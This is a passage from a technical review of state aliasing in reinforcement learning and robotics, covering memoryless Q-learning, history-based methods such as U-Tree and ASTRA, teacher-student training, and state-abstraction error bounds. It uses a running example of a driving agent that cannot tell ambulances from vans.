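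The researchers also built a practical method, LEEP, which trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them into one policy that keeps any action at least one of them favours. On four video games with 200 training levels each, LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO's results on new levels fell during training until they were worse than the untrained random policy's, while LEEP's did not. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so LEEP was not tested on objects that the generator never produced. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data.

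### Robots that receive an instruction and follow the camera

Recent robot policies are a clearer case of a sensed but unused feature, because the feature is the written instruction. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by trial and error. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three such models, all trained on a collection of more than a million robot episodes, to put a spoon on a towel. All three picked up a can of Coke instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

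Xing and colleagues trace the error to the way laboratories assemble these collections. Each laboratory contributes its own camera position and its own handful of tasks, so the view alone largely reveals the task. They measure the connection on a scale from 0 to 1. For two sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it equals

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total diversity of tasks and viewpoints within the sub-datasets, in bits. If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the connection is 1, so the camera position gives away the instruction completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the connection falls to one third. The researchers reproduced the failure on a real robot. They trained a policy on one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. Given B's instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out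 A's.

Training data alone does not determine whether a model ignores a feature. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues reported in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (October 2026) that models trained on the same demonstrations differed greatly in how often they followed the camera instead of the instruction. SmolVLA, a small model, never did so on the two simulated tasks. Replacing its language-and-vision component with PaliGemma produced the most susceptible of the variants. Neither size nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would fail.

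Gerigk and colleagues also found where in the network the camera images override the instruction. They blocked information from the images or the instruction at one layer at a time and measured the effect on the units that compute the action. In the early layers, images pulled these units towards the task that the viewpoint suggested. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to pull them back, but in the susceptible models this correction was weak or even reversed. A number called the action margin measures whether the network's activity for a mismatched pair of image and instruction is closer to its usual activity for the instructed task or for the task the viewpoint suggests. Over 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin tracked how often the robot did the wrong task, with a rank correlation of 0.83. All 21 used the same two tasks, so the correlation may not hold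 for others. The work still goes well beyond the 2019 experiments, because it shows a learned network receiving a distinction, losing it in some versions and recovering it in others.

### Telling an ignored feature from a missing one

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict the consequences of their actions, says that state aliasing can arise because the observation is insufficient, because the model compresses away a critical feature, or because it has not integrated the history correctly. The survey also says that a feature irrelevant to reward may still matter for safety. An agent can therefore discard a safety-relevant feature and still score well on its task.

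The survey's rule for assigning blame fits poorly with the 2019 diagnosis. Under the rule, a failure belongs to the earliest stage where something relevant to safety goes wrong, and "compression" applies only when the data contain the signal. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' simulator had no ambulances, so the rule would class the failure as a gap in the training data. The compression label better fits the maze games in which 5% of levels had the cheese elsewhere and the mouse still ran to the corner.

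To find the cause in a particular case, researchers can record pairs of situations that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same road with a van and with an ambulance, and train a classifier to tell them apart. They train it first on the agent's raw input and then on the output of each inner layer of the network, a technique called probing. Each layer computes its output from earlier layers, so a distinction that is absent from the input cannot appear in a later one.

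| Where a classifier can tell the ambulance from the van | Cause of the aliasing | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, even in a full record of past inputs | Missing feature | A new sensor or input, or a handover to someone who can see the ambulance |
| Only in a sequence of inputs | History not integrated | Memory |
| In the current input but not in the late layers | Feature compressed away | More training of the whole network, on cases where the distinction changes the reward |
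| In the late layers, although the action is the same | Feature kept but unused | More training, perhaps of the output layers alone |

A distinction may be present in an agent's activations even if a classifier fails to find it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), linear probes recovered a model's surroundings from its activations with only 39.1% accuracy. More flexible probes did better, which suggests that the information was there in a form that a linear probe could not read. The result also depends on how much of a layer the probe reads. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes that recovered an agent's plan for its next 16 steps, but the researchers could not tell whether the agent stored the plan square by square or spread it over neighbouring squares.

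Even if the classifier succeeds, the information it detects may have no influence on the agent's actions. Showing influence requires an intervention, such as removing the coin from the image or blocking one stream of information, as Langosco and Gerigk and their colleagues did. Wang and colleagues list both probes and interventions among the minimum evidence for a claim about what an agent's internal state preserves. The classifier test also requires recordings of ambulances, so designers can use it to confirm a suspicion but not to discover a feature they never thought of.

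If the network has compressed the feature away, retraining only its output layers will not help, because the distinction no longer reaches them. One remedy is an additional training objective. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), such an objective was essential for an agent to develop internal representations of space that researchers could read. A driving agent could similarly be trained to report whether an emergency vehicle is present. Gerigk and colleagues instead make the misleading cue less useful. During training, a classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the network is trained to make this harder. The image becomes an unreliable guide to the task, so the policy relies more on the instruction. They report that this often eliminates the problem, both in simulation and on real robots.

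Choosing the training cases well can reduce the number needed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a second program to favour levels in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner game, this taught the mouse to follow the cheese when only 1% of the original mazes had it outside the corner, compared with about 10% for ordinary random sampling. If the program could also edit mazes to move the cheese, the method could work even when every original maze had the cheese in the corner. The method assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels, and for an ambulance someone has to supply that reward. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose to hand over control instead of repairing the policy, partly because learning the right action everywhere can take much more data than learning where the agent is likely to be wrong.

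## The view that the hidden state can be recovered from history

The repairs for an ignored feature assume that the agent's current input reveals the ambulance. On a third account, the current input doesn't reveal it, but earlier input contained some sign of it. A driver who sees a large white vehicle in the mirror can make a good guess that it is an ambulance if they heard a siren ten seconds ago, but not from the mirror alone. If this is the cause of the blind spot, the agent needs a memory but no new sensors.

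This view is the oldest of the four accounts. Researchers developed it around 1990 using agents that learned in the same environment where they later acted, so the agents encountered the confusing situations during training. A driving agent whose simulator had no ambulances first encounters one on the road, and much of the older work doesn't apply to that case.

### An agent that looks at two blocks at a time

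*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing. Its agent receives only a partial description of its surroundings, because most of the detail has no bearing on the task and slows learning. The agent handles piles of coloured blocks through two markers, which work like pointers. The action marker fixes where it will pick up or put down a block, and the attention marker only gathers information. The agent's 20-bit input covers the colour, shape and stack height at each marker, how the two markers line up, and which colours are present anywhere in the scene.

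Two different piles can produce the same 20 bits if the markers point at similar parts of them. One pile can also produce many different inputs, depending on where the markers point. So φ depends on where the agent looks as well as on the real state.

To show how this disrupts learning, Whitehead and Ballard use a row of eight states, s₀ to s₆ and then a goal worth 5,000. Moving right is always best. With γ = 0.8, a state's value shrinks by a fifth for each extra step from the goal, so s₂ is worth 2,048 and s₅ is worth 4,000. If s₂ and s₅ look the same to the agent, the merged state is not a blind spot, because moving right is best in both. But merging them still ruins the policy, and the damage appears in s₃, which the agent perceives correctly.

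The reason is that Q-learning builds each estimate from the estimate for the next state. Suppose the agent always moves right, so that it passes through s₂ and s₅ equally often, and let V be its estimate for the merged state. Then s₄ is worth 0.8V and s₃ is worth 0.64V. From the merged state the agent goes half the time to s₃ and half the time to s₆, which is worth 5,000, so

V = ½ · 0.8 · 0.64V + ½ · 0.8 · 5,000

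This gives V ≈ 2,688 and a value of about 2,150 for s₄. At s₃ the agent can go right to a state that seems to be worth 2,150 or left to one that seems to be worth 2,688. It goes left to s₂, right to s₃, and left again. Because it now rarely reaches s₅, the average drops until going right has the higher estimated value, and the agent heads for the goal until the average recovers. Whitehead and Ballard report that the policy oscillates like this and never settles.

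They call an agent state consistent if one action is best in every real state that maps to it and has the same value in all of them. The agent state shared by the van and the removal truck in the earlier table is consistent. The one shared by the van and the ambulance is not, because they need different actions. The one shared by s₂ and s₅ is also inconsistent, because they need the same action but differ in value. Consistency is therefore stricter than having no blind spot.

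Whitehead and Ballard's remedy relies on the blocks world being deterministic. If the same action in the same real state always has the same result, a return below the estimate suggests that the agent state covers more than one real state. After moving a block, the agent shifts its attention marker four times and collects up to five views of the pile. It then finds the action with the highest value across these views. Whitehead and Ballard call this action the lion because it takes the lion's share of the credit or blame. If the outcome falls short of the lion's value, the algorithm resets that value to zero. Otherwise it makes an ordinary Q-learning update. The resets remove the influence of misleading views, and the agent learns where to look as well as which blocks to move.

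They tested it on 1,000 piles of four blocks, one of them green, with a reward for picking up the green block. The agent first learned the piles where nothing lay on top of the green block, then those with one, two and three blocks to remove. By the end it failed on fewer than 5% of piles.

The method needs at least one consistent view of every real state, so the missing information has to be somewhere the agent can look. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the exit bell and has to remember it until the next stop, which their agent could not do. The agent would also struggle in any world where outcomes depend on chance, because one bad outcome can wipe out the value of a good view. In the ambulance example, the first ambulance would reset the value of driving on to zero, the same as pulling over, however rare ambulances were. The rule resembles the definition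 of a blind spot in that one bad case is enough, whereas ordinary Q-learning averages over outcomes.

### What the average is

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out which average. Suppose that during training the agent follows a fixed rule that tries every action in every state, and that its learning rate shrinks over time in the usual way. Q-learning without memory then converges to

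Q(x, a) = Σ P(s | x, a) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(x′ | s, a) · max Q(x′, a′) ]

The first sum runs over real states, each weighted by P(s | x, a). Of the times the agent took action a in agent state x, this is the fraction in which the real state was s. The second sum runs over the next agent states because the learner has estimates only for agent states.

In the running example, the encounter ends after one action, so the second sum drops out and the value of driving on is again 1 − 21p. If the training environment contains ambulances that the agent cannot tell from vans, Q-learning will teach it to drive on when ambulances make up less than 1 in 21 encounters, about 4.8%, and to pull over when they make up more. Here p is the frequency of ambulances in training, which may not match their frequency on the road.

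| Ambulances in training | Rule learned | Reward where 1% are ambulances | Reward where 10% are ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Drive on | 0.79 | −1.1 |
| 10% | Pull over | 0 | 0 |

An engineer might well add extra ambulances to a simulator to give the agent enough practice with them. If the agent cannot distinguish ambulances from other large white vehicles, it learns from this practice to pull over for all of them.

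The agent's own behaviour also affects the weights. In an MDP, Q-learning reaches the same values whatever exploration rule the agent uses, provided that it tries everything often enough. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm can guarantee this under partial observability. Suppose many of the white vehicles near a hospital are ambulances. An agent that explores the hospital roads a lot will learn a high p and pull over for white vehicles all over town. The same dependence on visits causes the oscillation in the row of eight states.

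Merging two states can reduce an agent's total reward by an unlimited amount. Singh and colleagues prove this with two states that look identical. In each state, one action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses R and leaves it where it is. The two states swap the roles of the actions. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R on every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its discounted total is at best −8, compared with 10 for an agent that can see the state. Choosing by coin toss averages 0, which is better than always taking the same action. An agent that alternates between the two actions totals at least 8, because at worst it loses the first step and wins all the rest. Its observation never changes, so it relies entirely on remembering its last action.

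### Splitting merged states with memory

The ambulance example shows how much a memory can be worth. Suppose a siren is audible shortly before 90% of the encounters with ambulances, and before 2% of the others because an ambulance is passing on another street. Ambulances make up 1% of encounters. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an ambulance after a siren is

0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.02) ≈ 31%

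and after silence it is about 0.1%. An agent that remembers the siren should therefore pull over after hearing one and drive on otherwise. It earns an average of 0.95 per encounter, compared with 0.79 without memory and 0.99 with perfect recognition.

A weaker clue might not change what the agent should do. Before the agent hears anything, the odds of an ambulance are 1 to 99, and pulling over is the better choice only when they exceed 1 to 20. The clue therefore has to be about five times as common before ambulances as before other vehicles. If the agent heard sirens before 8% of ambulances and 2% of other vehicles, the probability of an ambulance after a siren would be about 4%, and the agent should still drive on.

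For this calculation the agent needs a model of how sirens and ambulances go together. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) proposed learning such a model alongside the policy. Its example is a robot that can see only forwards but has to decide whether to back up, which depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. The learned model keeps track of parts of the world that are out of view. It is probabilistic, so it can handle noisy sensors and actions that sometimes fail, and the system learns from experience which distinctions matter.

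Modelling everything the agent might perceive would be wasteful, so the agent in McCallum's *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (1993) splits an internal state only if doing so helps it predict future reward. McCallum's *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (1995) describes a faster-learning version that stores the agent's raw experiences in a tree, and already uses the phrase "state aliasing".

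The most developed version is McCallum's U-Tree algorithm, which *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) applies to driving. The agent starts with a single internal state, stores every experience in order and tries out possible distinctions, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, the action it took one step ago or what it saw two steps ago. It uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which judges whether two samples came from the same distribution, to check whether a distinction separates experiences with different future rewards. If it does, the agent adds the distinction to its tree as a branch and treats the two groups as different states. The algorithm treats present observations and memories in the same way, so it can both ignore a useless sensor and add a useful memory.

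McCallum's simulated driver steers through motorway traffic but can't control its speed. It can look at only one lane at a time, either forwards or backwards. It receives a penalty of 10 for scraping a slow truck, a penalty of 1 for each step that a fast truck honks behind it, and a reward of 0.1 for clear progress. Some situations require it to remember the last three steps. A table covering every possible three-step sequence of its 2,500 or so sensor readings would have more than 15 billion entries, while U-Tree used 143 internal states. U-Tree did better than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours.

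Singh and colleagues object that methods for estimating the hidden state from history usually assume something about the world in advance, such as how many states it has. These methods can also need a great deal of data and computation, and whatever the agent learns about acting is wasted until the state estimates become accurate. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for good memoryless policies instead.

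### Conflicting returns as a warning

When both real states behind an agent state appear in training, the agent's own results contain evidence that something is hidden. This evidence is hard to distinguish from chance, since a reward that is sometimes +1 and sometimes −20 might just be noisy.

One test compares the state values produced by temporal-difference learning, TD(λ), at the two extremes of its setting λ, 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the learner updates a state's value from its estimate for the next state. At λ = 1, it waits for the actual outcome. In an MDP both settings lead to the same values, but with hidden state they can differ.

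Suppose, for simplicity, that a siren precedes every ambulance and no other vehicle. The agent state records the siren while it sounds, but one step later the state records only a large white vehicle, and the agent drives on. Ambulances make up 1% of encounters, and there is no discounting.

| Agent state | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Siren, one step before the vehicle arrives | 0.79 | −20 |
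| Silence, one step before the vehicle arrives | 0.79 | 1 |
| Large white vehicle | 0.79 | 0.79 |

At λ = 0, the siren and the silence both lead to "large white vehicle", so they get its average value. At λ = 1, the learner links the siren to the −20 that follows. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) defines the λ-discrepancy as the weighted size of the difference between the Q-values learned at the two settings. In a maze task, the discrepancy was zero when the agent saw the full state and grew as more of it was hidden. A policy can have zero discrepancy even when part of the state is hidden, but the paper proves that if any policy has a discrepancy above zero, small random changes to the policy will almost surely reveal this.

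In the basic running example, no policy does. There is no siren and each encounter is a single step, so both settings give 1 − 21p for driving on, although individual returns range from −20 to +1. Because nothing earlier predicts the ambulance, the agent's world behaves like an MDP with a noisy reward. The test therefore finds aliasing that memory could help resolve but misses aliasing that leaves no trace in the agent's history. U-Tree's test has the same limit, because it can split a state only along a distinction the agent has recorded.

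None of these methods reveals the blind spot of an agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. Driving on always earns +1 there, and the agent starts merging different states only when it goes onto a real road. In the simulator, TD(λ) therefore gives the same value at every setting of λ, the lion algorithm's estimate never turns out too high, and U-Tree finds no pair of experiences worth separating.

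Engineers could run the tests on road recordings, but they would need a reward for each encounter and enough ambulances to compare. If 1% of large white vehicles were ambulances, a thousand encounters with such vehicles would include about ten, and the agent would have kept driving in front of all of them. The human labels that Ramakrishnan and colleagues collect serve a similar purpose without a reward signal.

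Engineers can also make the aliasing happen during training by putting ambulances into the simulator while restricting the agent to the inputs it will have on the road. The conflicting returns then appear before anyone is at risk, and the right answer in each case is available from the simulator.

### Copying a teacher that sees the whole state

Roboticists use that knowledge in teacher–student training, which Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) describe for walking robots in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*. The engineers train two policies in the simulator. The teacher receives everything the simulator contains, including quantities that a real robot can't measure directly, such as the friction of the ground or the exact forces on its feet. It can therefore learn to act almost perfectly. The student receives only what the robot's own sensors would provide.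 It learns to reproduce the teacher's actions by supervised learning, not from rewards, and the engineers then install it on the robot.

The student has the same difficulty as any other memoryless learner. In the ambulance example, the teacher drives on for vans and pulls over for ambulances, but both cases look the same to the student. What the student learns depends on how training measures the difference between its policy and the teacher's.

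If the action is a quantity, such as how far to move towards the kerb, training usually minimises the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's. The student then does best by outputting the average of the teacher's actions. If the teacher moves 3 metres for an ambulance and stays in lane otherwise, and ambulances make up 10% of encounters, the student moves 30 centimetres every time, which the teacher never does.

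If the student chooses from a list of actions, it learns the probability that the teacher would take each one. When ambulances make up 10% of encounters, it gives pulling over a probability of 0.1. If it then takes the most likely action, it will pull over only where ambulances make up more than half of encounters, whereas an agent that learned from rewards would switch at 4.8%. Between these two thresholds, the student drives on although pulling over would earn more. At 10%, it loses an average of 1.1 per encounter, while an agent that always pulled over would lose nothing. The copying objective counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, whether it lowers the reward by 20 or by 1.

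Memory alone doesn't fix this. In the siren example, the probability of an ambulance after a siren was 31%. A student that remembered the siren would learn that probability correctly but drive on anyway, because 31% is less than half, and would lose an average of 5.6 by doing so. One way to avoid the problem is to keep the extra information out of the policy's targets. Bao and colleagues mention giving it only to the critic, the component that estimates values during training. The policy then learns from rewards, so the size of each loss affects what it learns.

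Copying also cannot teach the student to look for information, because the teacher never needs to. A teacher that receives the ambulance's position as a number has no reason to check the mirror, so a student that imitates it may never collect the evidence that an ambulance is there. Whitehead and Ballard's agent learned from rewards instead, and it did learn where to look.

Bao and colleagues also note that the student can't do better than its teacher and that the method doesn't correct errors in the simulated physics. Engineers therefore often combine the method with a memory of recent observations and actions. In Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method developed for four-legged robots, a separate module uses the robot's recent history to infer a few numbers that summarise the current conditions, and the walking policy takes these numbers as an extra input. The approach suits walking because hidden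 conditions usually have effects that the robot can soon detect. For example, a robot that can't measure how slippery the floor is can still register that its last two steps slid.

### Correcting a crude simulator with recordings

The teacher–student method needs a simulator that contains the hidden feature, but Deng and colleagues address the case where the simulator lacks it. Their simulator reduces the NAO robot to a moving point, so a steady robot and a toppling one can look the same. But the toppling robot has just made a sharp turn, which shows in its positions and velocities over the previous second or so. A history of the simulator's four numbers can therefore contain information about the joints that no single moment does.

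This also changes how engineers should correct the simulator. They usually record the real robot and adjust the simulator until it predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Deng and colleagues show that this target is ill-defined when φ merges states, because the robot's next simplified state also depends on what happened earlier. A correction based on the present alone would treat situations with different likely outcomes as the same.

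Their method, ASTRA, bases the correction on history. The researchers record the real robot, and for each recorded step they place the simulator in the matching simplified state, give it the same command and compare its prediction with what the robot did. A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, reads the sequence of simplified states and actions and compresses it into a summary. Training pushes this summary to support three predictions:

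- the robot's next simplified state, which corrects the simulator
- the reward that the robot received
- the next summary

Theorists call a summary that does the last two jobs approximately well an approximate information state. It can replace the missing full state because the agent can use it to predict rewards without rereading the whole history. The researchers train the policy in the corrected simulator with the summary as its input. For the real robot, they train a second network that turns the robot's full history into a summary of the same kind.

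The method needed only a modest amount of real-world data. For the maze task, the researchers recorded 50 walks and expanded them to 200 by rotating and shifting them. For the kicking task, they recorded 200 attempts by a robot that moved at random. Comparing the method with others gives some idea of what history and recordings each contribute.

| Added to the crude simulator | Maze success | Kicking success |
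|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 7% |
| Further training of the policy on the recordings | 31% | 8% |
| A module that infers physical parameters from recent history | 51% | 10% |
| A history-based correction trained only to predict the next simplified state | 53% | 37% |
| ASTRA | 73% | 56% |

In the maze, history brought most of the early improvement, even without real recordings. In the kicking task, it did almost nothing until the researchers combined it with recordings, perhaps because the crude simulator got the contact between foot and ball badly wrong. However, these comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of any one ingredient. Some results also varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation was 17 percentage points for the third method in the maze and 22 for the fourth in the kicking task, compared with 5 for ASTRA in both.

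Deng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a long simulated maze by removing parts of ASTRA one at a time. The full method succeeded in 40% of trials. It succeeded in 35% without predicting the next summary and in 29% without predicting reward, close to the 27% for the version that predicted only the next simplified state. A memory trained to predict movement alone evidently lost information that mattered for the task. McCallum's rule of remembering only what helps predict reward is similar, though ASTRA also predicts movement.

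History could not make up for every omission. In simulated walking tests, the crudest model treated the upper body as one rigid piece, and policies from that simulator fell within 63 time steps when the researchers transferred them directly or with randomisation. ASTRA's stayed up longest. With a more complete model of the body, the simpler correction methods came close to a policy trained in the target environment. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that if a simulator leaves out too much, the history of what remains may not be enough, but they don't offer a way to tell in advance when that will happen.

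### Where the history does not help

The impossibility argument for memoryless agents extends to agents with memory when two histories are identical. Suppose an ambulance encounter and a van encounter produce exactly the same sequence of observations and actions. Any fixed policy, whatever it remembers, takes the same action at the end of both, so if no action is acceptable in both, it goes wrong in one of them. In the siren example, one ambulance in ten arrives in silence. The agent with memory earns 0.95 per encounter and fails a tenth as often as the memoryless agent, but it still drives on in front of every silent ambulance, so silence followed by a large white vehicle remains a blind spot at the earlier margin of 2.

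The history can also contain a trace that the agent can no longer access. If the agent's window covers five seconds and the siren stopped ten seconds ago, the window no longer includes it. A recurrent network has no fixed window, but training determines what it carries forward, and it will drop any information that never helped.

This matters most for simulator-trained agents. A simulator might play occasional sirens as background noise but have no emergency vehicles. An agent with memory could remember each siren, but in the simulator a siren makes no difference to any later reward. U-Tree would test the distinction, find no difference in the returns and leave it out of the tree, which is correct by its own standard. On a real road, the agent could then hear and remember a siren but would not have learned to connect it with pulling over. Adding memory to an agent helps only if its training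 contains cases where remembering improves the reward.

ASTRA's recordings supplied such cases. Every walk through the maze involved corners, so 50 recordings were enough to show where the real robot departed from the moving point. Ambulances are much rarer. If they made up 1% of encounters with large white vehicles, 50 recorded encounters would have a 61% chance of including none.

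## The view that merging states is necessary and usually harmless

Researchers who study state abstraction merge states deliberately to make a problem small enough to solve, and they have worked out when this makes the agent perform worse. On their account, every usable agent merges states all the time, and merging a van with an ambulance is one of the few cases that do harm. This differs from the picture so far, in which state aliasing looked like a defect that engineers should repair with a new sensor, more varied training or a memory.

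*State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, who can ignore where the car is. An agent that ignored nothing would be unworkable, because thirty yes-or-no facts about a road already give more than a billion situations, and the agent would need separate values for each one.

Merging also makes better use of limited data. Suppose the reward for an action varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 1. An average over 100 encounters is typically off by 0.1. If the agent divides the same encounters evenly among 25 finer states, each average uses only four encounters and is typically off by 0.5, which could easily hide a real difference of 0.3 between two actions. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) proposes a statistical test for choosing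 how finely to divide the states when data are scarce.

### Five rules for merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered the known ways of merging states by how much they preserve. Their *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* restates the results. The rules below are listed from strictest to loosest. Planning computes a policy from a known model of the merged problem, while Q-learning learns from experience alone.

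| What merged states must share | Policy from planning | Policy from Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Every action's reward and the probabilities of what follows | Optimal | Optimal |
| Every action's value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
| Every action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, though the learned values may never settle |
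| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can be suboptimal |

Merges that follow the strictest rule are called bisimulations. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states may be merged if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability. The van and the removal truck from the earlier table could satisfy this definition even if they do different things after the encounter, as long as the results fall into the same groups.

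Two invented roads, one wide and one narrow, illustrate the looser rules. On both, a van is behind the agent's car. On the wide road, driving on earns 1 and pulling over earns 0. On the narrow road, driving on also earns 1, but pulling over earns −5 because the car scrapes a barrier. The three strictest rules keep the roads separate because pulling over has different values. The fourth rule merges them because driving on is the best action on both and has the same value. If driving on were also best on a third road but earned 3, only the loosest rule would merge that road with these two.

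Q-learning may not settle under the fourth rule because its estimate for pulling over varies between 0 and −5, depending on how often the agent has recently been on each road. The estimate never gets near 1, so the agent keeps driving on. If the agent explores by a fixed rule, the mixture of roads stabilises and so does the estimate.

The loosest rule fails for the same reason that Whitehead and Ballard's agent never settled in its row of eight states, where the merged states shared a best action but not the value of that action. This kind of merge does no harm in the running example, because no earlier decision depends on the value of the encounter. Whitehead and Ballard's requirement that agent states be consistent is the same as the fourth rule.

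Looser rules allow much smaller problems. Walsh and colleagues use a grid world where the agent's state consists of its two coordinates, a colour and a counter. The colour affects the cost of one useless action, so the third rule keeps it, while the fourth drops both the colour and the counter. If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, every grid position has 10,000 versions in the full problem, 100 under the third rule and one under the fourth. The loosest rule also drops one of the coordinates, and planning then produces a worse policy.

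But applying the third or fourth rule requires knowing the values of the best actions, which usually means having solved the problem already. Walsh and colleagues suggest solving a sample of other problems from the same family and keeping every feature that matters in at least one of them. They note that the selected features may be inadequate if the sample is small or the new problem is unusual. A simulator without ambulances is such a sample. No value in it depends on whether the vehicle behind is an ambulance, so the method would correctly drop that feature for the simulator, even though it matters on the road.

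### How much an approximate merge can cost

Few real situations have exactly equal values, so exact rules may merge very little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, tested a random problem with 100 states in which the third rule could not merge any two. They therefore studied rules with a tolerance, ε. Two real states may share an agent state if, for every action, their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε. (The 2019 definition of a blind spot used the same letter for a different quantity, the margin for an acceptable action.)

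The merged problem gives each agent state a weighted average of the rewards and transitions of its real states. Abel and colleagues bound the loss in three steps:

1. Averaging introduces an error of at most ε at each step. Discounted over all later steps, the errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). Every value in the merged problem is therefore within ε/(1 − γ) of the true one.
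2. The agent chooses the action with the highest merged value. That value may be too high by ε/(1 − γ), and the value of the best action may be too low by the same amount. A single choice therefore falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. An agent that makes such a choice at every step loses in total, from any real state, at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the value Abel and colleagues used in their experiments. The largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and the bound is 800ε. The agent loses at most 0.8, or 4% of the maximum, when ε = 0.001, and at most 8 when ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.025 the bound reaches 20, so it no longer guarantees anything.

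The bound describes the worst case, and the researchers' experiments usually lost less value than it allows. In a small version of Taxi, where the agent drives passengers to their destinations, the researchers could merge some states at a tolerance between 0.02 and 0.025 without losing any value, although the bound allowed a loss of at least 16. With larger tolerances, the agent's results fell steeply. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent can't earn any reward once a merge hides something it needs to complete the trip. In the random problem, value declined smoothly because many policies were nearly as good as the best one.

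The second step of the proof also applies to blind spots. If 2ε/(1 − γ) is smaller than the margin δ, the agent's action is acceptable in every real state, so no merge creates a blind spot. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.95, any margin above 0.04 is enough. This holds even for real states that the simulator left out, because some weights in the average can be zero as long as they all add up to 1. A simulator with vans but no ambulances amounts to a merged problem with zero weight on ambulances.

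Suppose the simulator also lacks horseboxes, and driving on in front of a white horsebox earns 0.9 instead of 1. Each encounter is a single step, so γ doesn't matter, and the agent's choice can earn at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 less than the best action. Here it loses nothing, because driving on is still best. For ambulances, the value of driving on differs by 21, the full range of rewards in the example, so the bound of 2 × 21 = 42 is larger than any possible loss.

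Applying this bound requires the optimal Q-values. Abel and colleagues also give one for merges based on similar rewards and transition probabilities, which engineers could estimate without first solving the problem:

(2ε + 2γε(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³

Here N is the number of real states. For 100 states and γ = 0.95, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000013, and in practice nobody could measure a road that precisely.

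Later work has refined these results. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) measures the spread of Q-values separately for each merged state. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) builds on bisimulation metrics, which replace the yes-or-no test of bisimulation with a distance between states. An earlier bound on the error in optimal values was 2σ/(1 − γ), where σ reflects the distances between merged states, but it becomes loose when γ is close to 1. The generalized metric gives tighter bounds and also applies to states from two different MDPs. This is closer to the case of a simulator and a road, although the road must also be an MDP.

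*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* shows that the loss also depends on how one converts the policy for merged states back into a policy for the original ones. A more careful conversion has a better guarantee and did better on randomly generated problems. The paper explains this partly by the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. In the running example, the gap on an ordinary road is 1, so errors of less than 0.5 in each estimate cannot change the agent's choice. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends such bounds to problems without discounting.

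Once several real states share an agent state, the next observation may depend on more than the current one, so the agent's world may no longer behave like a Markov decision process. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that near-optimal performance is still possible in that case, provided that the merge meets other conditions.

### Which merges create a blind spot

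For a simulator-trained agent, the practical question is whether one action is good enough in all the real states behind an agent state. There are three cases:

- **Harmless:** the agent's learned action is acceptable in every real state.
- **Avoidable by caution:** some action is acceptable in every real state, but the agent learned a different one.
- **Unavoidable without new information:** no action is acceptable in every real state.

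In the running example, the shortfall is 20 for driving on in front of an ambulance and 1 for pulling over needlessly. The case that merging states is harmless here depends on the margin.

| Margin δ | Acceptable with a van behind | Acceptable with an ambulance behind | Case for an agent that drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Drive on | Pull over | Unavoidable without new information |
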